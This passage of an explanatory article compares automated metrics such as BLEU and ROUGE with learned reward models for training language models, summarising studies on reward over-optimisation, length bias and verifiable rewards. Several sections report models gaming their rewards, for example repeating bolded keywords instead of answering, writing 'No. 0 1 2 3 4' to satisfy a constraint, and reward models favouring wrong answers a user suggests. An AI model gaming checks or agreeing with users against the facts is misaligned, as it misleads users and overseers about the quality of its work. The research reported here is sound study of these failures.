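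When the weights were scaled to total 9, METEOR had 8.67, suggestions 0.16 and importance 0.11. The other six parts, including criticism, each had the minimum of 0.01. METEOR needs a fairly large weight to have any influence, because its score stayed at or below about 0.1 during training while some others reached 0.8. But even at 0.1, it contributes 0.87 to the reward, far more than all the other parts together.

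Taechoyotin and Acuna then trained one model with the fitted weights and another with every part weighted 1. They found the equally weighted model's reviews more substantive. People may have preferred reviews that discussed the paper in detail, or just longer reviews, which can match more of the paper's words. The fitted weights don't show which explanation is right. The researchers also held no new human vote on the two models' reviews, so the apparent advantage of equal weights rests on their own reading.

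Setting the weights by hand makes the developer's priorities explicit, though the weights may be arbitrary. Fitted weights reflect choices people actually made, but they can also reproduce people's shortcuts, and they depend on which features the developer chose to measure. A preference reward model learns both the features and their weights.

### Are metrics and reward models the same thing?

Gehrmann sees metrics and reward models as the same kind of tool and argues that keeping the two fields separate leads researchers to repeat mistakes. According to Gehrmann, Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with people's preferences in their work on human feedback but ignored newer semantic metrics and existing collections of human judgements.

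To show what this separation costs, Gehrmann tested COMETKiwi on a benchmark for reward models. The task was to identify which of two translations people had rated higher, using only the difficult cases. COMETKiwi was three years old and had 550 million parameters. Its accuracy is compared here with that of the two best language models from the original benchmark, in per cent:

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | COMETKiwi |
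|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| Chinese–English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English–German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| English–Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

COMETKiwi was clearly best for translations into Chinese and nearly tied for best into German, but did poorly into English. The benchmark's creators had concluded that difficult translations required more sophisticated evaluation methods, but they had not tested any existing translation metric.

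Gehrmann also tested whether models could detect if a summary was supported by its article, using 7,793 examples with human labels. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the labels, though it had the advantage of training on similar data. The language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 0.50. The two reasoning models' judgments matched on 89% of the summaries, whereas human raters had agreed on 73%, so these models may share biases.

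These tests support using a specialised metric when one exists for the task. They are weaker evidence about preference reward models, because they compared specialised metrics with general language models acting as judges. Gehrmann also writes that metrics based on meaning led to much less reward hacking than metrics based on word overlap. Yan and colleagues' results for COMET fit this, but they also found that BLEURT caused a far worse collapse than BLEU.

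Gehrmann accepts that metrics and reward models have different requirements. A metric usually measures one clearly defined quality, so that different organisations can compare their results. A general reward model has to score many kinds of output and also reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests a model should refuse. MetaMetrics, which combines existing metrics, scored highly on both a translation benchmark and a reward model benchmark, but with a different model for each.

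## Why reward models trained on human comparisons took over

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained reward models on human judgements, first of summaries and then of replies to general instructions. These models largely replaced BLEU and ROUGE as training rewards for open-ended text. By then, Google's raters had seen no benefit from a BLEU-like reward in translation, and Paulus and colleagues had found that the summaries with the best ROUGE scores were the hardest to read. Reward models also had faults, several of which persist in 2026, but training on them produced text that people clearly preferred.

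### How often automated scores pick good summaries

A reward used to train a summariser has to distinguish good summaries of an article from bad ones. Böhm, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), using an existing set of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. One of the five was the reference, and the others came from four summarisation systems. Five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1.

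Rank correlations with these ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 for the versions of ROUGE and from 0.26 to 0.32 for the versions of BLEU. Comparing the summary and the reference as vectors gave a correlation of at most 0.33.

Böhm and colleagues then called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the best two for its article. Of the summaries that an automated score marked as good, only 39% to 44% met this definition. Random picks would have been right at most 40% of the time, since no more than two of the five summaries for each article could count as good. The scores also missed more than half of the good summaries.

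A reward mainly has to separate the best summaries from mediocre ones. ROUGE-2 was especially weak at this, because the summaries people rated highest had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those they rated lower.

### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm and colleagues used the same ratings to train a reward model that scores a summary using the article instead of a reference summary. BERT turns both texts into vectors, and a small network converts these into a score. They left BERT unchanged because they had so few ratings.

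They tried two ways of training the network. One predicted each rating directly. The other turned the ratings of each article's five summaries into ten pairs and trained the network to score the better summary in each pair higher. On articles held back from training, the rank correlation was 0.487 with the first method and 0.505 with the second. Of the summaries picked by the network trained on pairs, 56% were good. Most of the improvement over ROUGE therefore came from using human judgements and BERT, and only a little from training on pairs.

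The most informative test used the same summariser with both rewards. The summariser selects sentences from the article and then rephrases them, and the reward trains only the selection step. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The average was 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward and 2.20 with the learned reward, which gave the better summary for 75% of the articles, compared with 15% for ROUGE. The ROUGE-1 score was lower with the learned reward, at 39.2 compared with 40.9. Six of the summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained repetition, compared with two from the other version.

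In another test, with five raters and 30 articles, a system with the learned reward averaged 2.52, and two ROUGE-trained systems averaged 2.27 and 1.66. This comparison is weaker evidence about the reward because the systems differed in other ways. The system with the learned reward trained afresh on every test article and earned a bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences, which often summarize a news story well.

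Both tests were small, and the rephrasing part of the first system had still learned from reference summaries. But 2,500 ratings produced a better reward than ROUGE, which could use the dataset's approximately 287,000 references.

### The comparison loss

Stiennon and colleagues asked people for comparisons from the start. Labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries and chose the better one. The reward model was a copy of the supervised summariser with a new final layer that returns a single number, r. Training lowered this loss:

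loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the post, y₁ is the summary the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. If the model scores the preferred summary 1.2 and the other 0.2, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other summary, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards each other and eventually into the opposite order.

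The reward model is again a Bradley–Terry model, with a neural network in place of hand-picked features. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

When Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, they had labellers rank four to nine replies at a time. This produced comparisons much faster, since a ranking of four replies yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one step.

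A reward model trained on human comparisons can detect some of the errors that n-gram counts miss. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in summaries, as with the senator and the minister in the earlier example. Their larger reward model scored the original summary higher than the altered one about 97% of the time.

### Agreement with people as summaries improve

The same study measured how often different scores agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in a pair always came from the same model with the same settings, so a score could not do well just by recognising the better model. The table gives the percentage of agreement for three summarisers, where guessing would give 50%:

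| Compared with a labeller's choice | Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | Supervised, 6.7 billion | Trained on preferences, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| Reward model (6.7 billion) | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |

ROUGE was only slightly useful for picking the better summary when the summaries came from the supervised models, and it was no help when they came from the preference-trained model. For those, choosing the longer summary worked better.

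ROUGE is not responsible for all of this decline, because labellers also agreed less with each other about the preference-trained model's summaries, probably because the two summaries in a pair were both good and differed less. The reward model's agreement fell too, but it remained about as good a guide as a second labeller. The test was also harder for the reward model than for ROUGE. The summariser had been trained to raise this reward model's score, and a score usually becomes less reliable once a model has learned to raise it.

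A likely reason ROUGE failed is that the summaries had become better than the references, so resembling a reference was no longer a sign of quality. Labellers preferred the larger preference-trained model's summary to the reference, written by the post's author, about 70% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues found that the reference summaries for news articles were poor as well. On a scale of 1 to 7, labellers rated the CNN and Daily Mail references 5.54 on average, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the reference scored at least three points lower than those sentences. In 13 it left out a key point, often because its author assumed readers knew the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. A model with a perfect ROUGE score would reproduce these faults.

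### Selecting the best of many samples

A score that agrees with people on ordinary outputs can still fail when outputs are optimized to raise it. Best-of-N selection can test this without further training. A model generates N outputs for the same input, and the one with the highest score is selected. As N grows, the selected outputs score higher and are more likely to exploit any flaw in the scoring.

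Stiennon and colleagues sampled N summaries per post from their smaller supervised model, with N as high as 2,048. They selected summaries using either ROUGE or one of three reward models, then had people compare the selected summaries with the references. Quality peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, even though ROUGE had access to each post's reference and the reward models did not.

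This experiment doesn't show what training on ROUGE would have done. It is also a mild test, because best-of-N selection can only choose from what the model already writes. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and only 6.6 for N = 2,048, whereas the main reinforcement learning runs in the same study reached 14 and 18.

Training might give similar results, since with the reward models, best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality whenever they reached the same average reward. Nobody checked whether the same holds for ROUGE. The direct evidence comes from Böhm and colleagues, who trained the same system on each kind of reward, and from the unreadable summaries that Paulus and colleagues' system produced.

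### Requests with no single right answer

In summarisation, ROUGE could be computed against reference summaries. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to train OpenAI's GPT-3 on whatever its users asked for, and most of those requests had no natural reference. When their contractors sorted the requests into categories, generating text made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%. Summarisation, which much of the research on rewards had studied, accounted for 4.2%, and translation had no category of its own.

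One of their example prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Another asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Two excellent answers to either prompt might share few phrases, but a labeller can still say which is better.

InstructGPT first learned from about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by contractors, and then from a reward model trained on human preferences. Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

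The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public datasets rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the FLAN model 78% of the time and to those of the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to public datasets favouring tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, and having less varied inputs than real requests. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of users' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

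This comparison does not test automated scores as rewards, though it is often relevant to the case against them, because the FLAN and T0 models learned by imitating reference answers. Much of InstructGPT's advantage also came from its supervised stage. Against a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, the T0 model won 27% of comparisons, the FLAN model 30% and InstructGPT 73%. So training on demonstrations for realistic requests was a large improvement over training on public datasets, and the preference reward added another.

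Training on preferences also made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including French–English translation. Mixing ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning reduced these declines, much as the mixed loss had made ROUGE-trained summaries readable again, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 in translation.

### Over-optimising a preference reward model

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so training can exploit its errors just as it exploits those of ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers on an early version of their reward model, using different KL penalties. Modest training improved the summaries. With further training, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

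Measuring this with people is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the comparisons, a second reward model learned from these labels, and a policy trained on the second model's scores. Researchers could then track the gold score throughout. In reinforcement learning it follows this curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

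Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score rises until d is about 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20), then falls back to its starting value at a KL divergence of about 148.

The same study cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. At any distance from the starting model, a penalty raised the learned reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that setup, the penalty appears to have been no better than stopping training earlier.

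Methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent performance from declining and may have made the decline worse.

More comparisons postpone the problem, but at a steep price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence may not exceed K:

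gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

The reasoning resembles that for best-of-N sampling. If the quality of possible replies follows a bell curve, the best of m replies exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, so they can't identify a reply much better than the best of those. Moving further from the starting model therefore helps only until the distance K is roughly as large as log M, because beyond that point training optimizes for differences that the data cannot support.

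Under this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only 22%. Doubling the gain attainable with 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, which a gold model of 70 billion parameters labelled. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

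The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing how good the replies are. In practice, they can collect new comparisons where the current reward model is failing. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons and later ones on growing collections that included outputs from their newest summarisers, ending with 64,832 comparisons. Both ROUGE and reward models can be exploited. Perhaps the most important practical difference is that ROUGE is a fixed formula, while developers can use new comparisons to train a reward model to give lower scores to the outputs that exploited it.

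### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

The best-documented flaw in preference reward models is a bias towards long answers. In the Reddit experiments, length differences accounted for about a third of the preference-trained model's advantage over the supervised one at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held equal, labellers still preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

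The reward model favoured longer summaries more than the labellers did. When people's improvements to a summary made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so no more than two-thirds of the time. When the improvements made it longer, the model preferred the edited version about as often as people did, 89% of the time. Even when posts told an embarrassing story and asked for no advice, the smaller reward model preferred the reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end about 66% of the time.

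Length is still a problem in 2026. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward model doubled the model's average answer length on a test of open-ended requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to account for length kept the average at 1,178, and the model's score on the test rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Developers have also tried to correct length bias in reward models themselves, sometimes too much. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark. For school mathematics problems, the study paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five did much better when the correct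 answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

Two other biases concern tone. Every model scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt instead, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model would otherwise have judged correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

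InstructGPT had the opposite problem of expressing too much doubt. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their own instruction to labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Biases of this kind therefore depend on the labels and instructions, and a developer can reverse them unintentionally.

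Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. The same method didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. When it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or had other side effects.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The model's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice results did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty was the cause.

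Developers usually check such corrections on a fixed collection of texts. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed collection can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it elsewhere, because the trained model writes different texts from those in the collection. They recommend measuring several biases at once in what the trained model writes. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

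Training on ROUGE also led models to add words, but a long, confident reply that agrees with the user is harder to recognise as faulty than a summary that ends in fragments.

### Errors that labellers miss

A reward model learns what labellers like, and labellers may value other things above accuracy or fail to check it. The instructions in the Reddit study listed accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear, and told labellers to give earlier criteria more weight. Stiennon and colleagues printed one deliberately chosen example in which a bride-to-be worried that she would cry while shopping for a dress. One summary added doubts about trying on dresses that were not in her post. The other was accurate but missed most of the post. Labellers preferred the inaccurate summary by four votes to three.

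Labellers for InstructGPT put helpfulness first during training. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, and described these two qualities as what they really cared about.

Preference training did not make accuracy worse overall in either study. Labellers rated the preference-trained summaries as more accurate than the supervised ones, though the gain in coverage was larger. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from the given text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But that difference also reflects InstructGPT's supervised training, and labellers could count only the inventions they noticed. Roit and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding consistency directly can improve it more than preference training does.

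### Noisy labels and their cost

Human comparisons are also inconsistent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one label. In their Reddit study, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually paid for one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

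This noise persists with newer models. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. None reached a ROC AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Adding four automatic measurements of each reply (its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal) raised the best result to 0.84. Simple computed scores can therefore still help a preference model, although many other researchers are trying to remove the influence of one of them, length.

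The labels for the Reddit study took thousands of hours of paid work and much of the researchers' own time. Labellers had to pass a paid trial, and before each comparison they read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they understood. ROUGE requires none of this labelling once the references exist. Reinforcement learning for the study's larger model then took about 320 GPU-days.

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test the obvious alternative of paying people to write excellent summaries for as many hours as labellers spent on comparisons, then training on those summaries. Their results show that training on comparisons worked better than training on the existing Reddit references, but not that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time.

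Reinforcement learning required little extra computation for a large developer. For the largest InstructGPT model, it used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Human labour was harder to scale. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, name its high cost as one reason developers began to collect preferences from language models instead. An early system in 2022 combined human labels for helpfulness with a language model's labels for harmlessness, so part of its reward was again automated.

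## Automated rewards for general instructions

BLEU needs a reference for every input, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had none for most of the requests people sent to GPT-3. Strong language models have since made references cheap. Chang and colleagues paid only about $352 in total for four leading models' answers to 50,000 prompts, partly because one of the models was free at the time. Their method, BLEUBERI, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses BLEU as the reward for training models to follow general instructions. Other researchers have also returned to automated rewards, but instead of BLEU they use programs that check length and format, or language models that grade answers against written criteria.

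### How often BLEU agrees with chatbot users

Chang and colleagues first tested BLEU on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two chatbots and choose the better answer. They sampled 900 comparisons without ties and kept the 889 for which every reference model had given a valid answer. BLEU's choice was the answer with the higher score:

| Method of choosing | Agreement with users (%) |
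|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1 |
| BLEU, reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| BLEU, reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72 |
| BLEU, references from five models | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

The final version of the paper still gives two figures for the larger reward model, 77.6% in the detailed results and 75.6% in the introduction. With 889 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references was close to the reward models by either figure. BLEU combined with a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone.

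The quality of the reference clearly mattered, since BLEU with references from the smallest model did worse than choosing the longer answer. The reference's length mattered too. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the chatbots' answers, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. BLEU's brevity penalty may explain much of the difference. With a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies the scores of a 100-word answer and a 120-word answer by 0.55 and 0.72. With a 450-word reference, it multiplies them by 0.03 and 0.06, so the longer answer gets twice the score for its length alone.

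These results look much better than BLEU's record in translation, where in 2024 it ranked translations of the same sentence no better than a control did. The chatbot test was probably easier, because the two answers came from different chatbots, which could differ a lot in quality, and there were no ties. During training, one model writes all the answers the reward has to rank. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from the same model, ROUGE did little better than guessing. The 74.2% figure therefore probably overstates how well BLEU ranks answers during training.

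In a larger sample of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. This may be because a correct solution can be written in many ways and because BLEU's standard tokenizer splits equations badly.

### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts with reference answers from a public dataset. Most of the prompts were writing tasks. They had each base model answer the prompts, scored the answers with BLEU, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. They then trained each model with GRPO for one pass over its 5,000 prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt.

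They compared this with GRPO on the scores of the 8-billion-parameter reward model, GRPO on random rewards, and supervised training on the same references. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of general instructions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
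| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU produced almost 90% as much gain as the reward model for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 60% as much for the smaller Qwen model. Random rewards barely helped one model and harmed the other, so these gains require an informative reward, unlike some gains in mathematics.

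BLEU compares less well with supervised training. One pass of supervised training involves far fewer updates than GRPO. When Chang and colleagues matched the number of updates, supervised training beat GRPO with BLEU rewards on both Qwen models. On Llama, the two were almost equal, and a single supervised pass did slightly better than both. BLEU requires the same references as supervised training, so these averages give little reason to choose reinforcement learning over the simpler method.

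Reinforcement learning may still have produced better style. Answers from the supervised version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 947 tokens and were more repetitive than those from the BLEU-trained version, which averaged 686. Computing BLEU is also up to 48 times faster than running the smaller reward model.

The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the model averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, compared with 40.7 after training on random prompts. Training on prompts where the model already scored well gave an average of 33.4, slightly below the starting model.

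GPT-4.1 mini judged all four benchmarks. Language models wrote over half of the references, and a language model judge may favour their style, so the benchmark scores need support from other evidence.

### Factual accuracy and human ratings

One such piece of evidence is VeriScore, which searches the web to check the separate claims in an answer. Chang and colleagues used it to test the versions of Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions, with F1@K as the measure:

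| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU model also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims were supported. The model trained with the reward model wrote answers almost twice as long, and 56.0% of its claims were supported.

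These scores don't show whether an answer is right. One question asked for the age of the world's oldest verified living person. All three models named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022. The BLEU model never gave an age, but it earned credit for other claims, such as that Tanaka had lived through the First World War. The checker was also inconsistent. It accepted the claim that Tanaka "lived through the Great Depression" but rejected almost the same claim a few lines later.

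In the human evaluation, two co-authors who had not helped set up the task compared 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU model and one from the model trained with the reward model, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs and the BLEU answer in at most 52.5%. Where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evaluation found no sign of the severe damage that ROUGE did to news summaries, but it was too small to show that the two rewards are equally good.

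### Human preferences in the references

BLEUBERI uses no reward model, but human preferences may still affect its training through the reference answers. People wrote about 45% of these references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. Developers had trained those models on human preferences, which influenced the tone, structure and level of detail of their answers. A model that learns to resemble those answers can pick up the same qualities without training on any preference comparisons.

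Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources:

| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original mix of human and model answers | 45.3 |
| Original mix and four models, together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The models that wrote the references were all finished chat models, whose training normally includes human preferences or similar feedback. Chang and colleagues did not train a model on only the human-written references, or on references from a model without preference training, so their results can't show how much these preferences matter. The original mix did best, which suggests that human writing helped, but the mix also differed from the other sources in length and style.

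References from Llama, a fairly small model, worked almost as well as Claude's, so the reference writer doesn't have to be one of the strongest models. Gemini's references produced almost no improvement. They averaged 670 tokens, but the model being trained could write at most 512, so it could rarely avoid the brevity penalty.

### Why BLEU worked better than in earlier research

In 2017, Paulus and colleagues trained summarisers with ROUGE as the reward and got summaries that ended in broken fragments. Chang and colleagues credit their better results to stronger base models and better references and training algorithms.

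Their results support the first explanation. Qwen's pretraining probably included examples of instruction following, whereas Llama needed supervised training before it could handle chat prompts. Training with BLEU as the reward then raised Llama's average by only 3.1 points, compared with 10.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. A reward based on word overlap may work best when a model can already write good answers and only has to produce them more often.

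The explanation based on references is also plausible. Paulus and colleagues used news references that readers rated below the first three sentences of the article. A leading chat model's answers are usually much better than a small base model's, so the small model improves by becoming more like such a reference. This advantage should shrink as the trained model approaches the quality of its references, as happened with ROUGE in the Reddit experiments.

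There is less evidence that the algorithm made a difference. GRPO compares each answer with several others, but minimum risk training already did this in 2015. Chang and colleagues also did not test an older algorithm on their data.

The short training may also have helped. The model saw 5,000 prompts once, far fewer examples than Paulus and colleagues used, so it had less opportunity to learn to exploit flaws in the score. Using 5,000 prompts instead of 1,000 did not raise the average for Qwen2.5-7B, and nobody has shown what much longer training on BLEU would do. The model trained on BLEU began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues doubt that this was reward hacking and suggest that GRPO amplified a habit from pretraining. The model trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!"

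BLEU has also been a useful reward for answering questions about speech recordings. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model with BLEU, METEOR or one of three versions of ROUGE as the reward. As in the captioning experiments of 2016, each score improved most when it was the reward, usually to the detriment of the others. Training with BLEU gave the best average score.

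### Programs that check constraints

Some instructions, such as "answer in at most 100 words" and "use the word *budget* three times", need no reference because a short program can check whether a response follows them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such checks and on known answers to mathematics problems. The result of the check is used as the reward in place of a reward model's score. In Tülu 3, this stage came after preference training.

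Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, went further and trained on constraints alone, with up to five or six in each prompt. They tested their models on IFEval, which has 25 types of constraint, and on their own benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 types that were not in the training data. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures the general quality of answers:

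| Training of the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then preference training (DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then verifiable rewards, as released | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Or, after DPO, constraint rewards only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Or, after DPO, constraint rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints alone greatly improved the model's ability to follow them, including unfamiliar ones, but undid more than half of the AlpacaEval gain from preference training. One training prompt shows how this can happen. It asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", several other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never answered the question.

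To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues brought back a preference reward model. If V is the reward for the constraints and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

The threshold of 7, which was close to the reward model's average score, recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval. But the IFBench score fell to 30, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

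The problem also affects evaluation. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rated leading models both on whether they met the constraints and on how well they answered the underlying request. Models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request received a quality rating of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and its rating fell to 2.00, although IFBench counted the answer as a success. Awkward constraints unavoidably reduce quality somewhat, but having to include five numbers shouldn't prevent a model from giving an explanation.

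Yoon and colleagues then trained five model configurations. On average, constraint rewards raised the share of prompts for which the models met every constraint from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Their remedy, CALIF, needs no reward model. It uses the starting model to measure how likely each answer would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraints. A string of keywords would be very unlikely. Rewarding this probability directly doesn't work, because the model learns to write repetitive, predictable text, so CALIF rewards only a middle range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The average log probabilities per token of these two answers, given the request alone, set the lower and upper limits:

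- Below the lower limit, the answer gets only its constraint reward.
- Between the limits, it gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper limit, it gets nothing.

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so if they all meet every constraint, the small bonus alone determines which ones training reinforces. However, a string of keywords that meets the constraints still gets a higher reward than a good answer that meets none.

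With CALIF, answer quality stayed at 4.59, and the share of prompts with all constraints met rose to 34.6%, less than half the gain from constraint rewards alone. On three other benchmarks with broader requirements, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary constraint rewards did so in 14. These quality ratings also came from language models.

Code can't check some constraints, such as a request for a friendly tone. *VerIF* (2025) therefore checks constraints with code where possible and uses a language model for the rest. The language model assesses all the remaining constraints in one pass to save time.

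### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric extends this idea from constraints to the content of an answer. It is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria the answer meets. If sₖ is 1 when the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight, the reward is:
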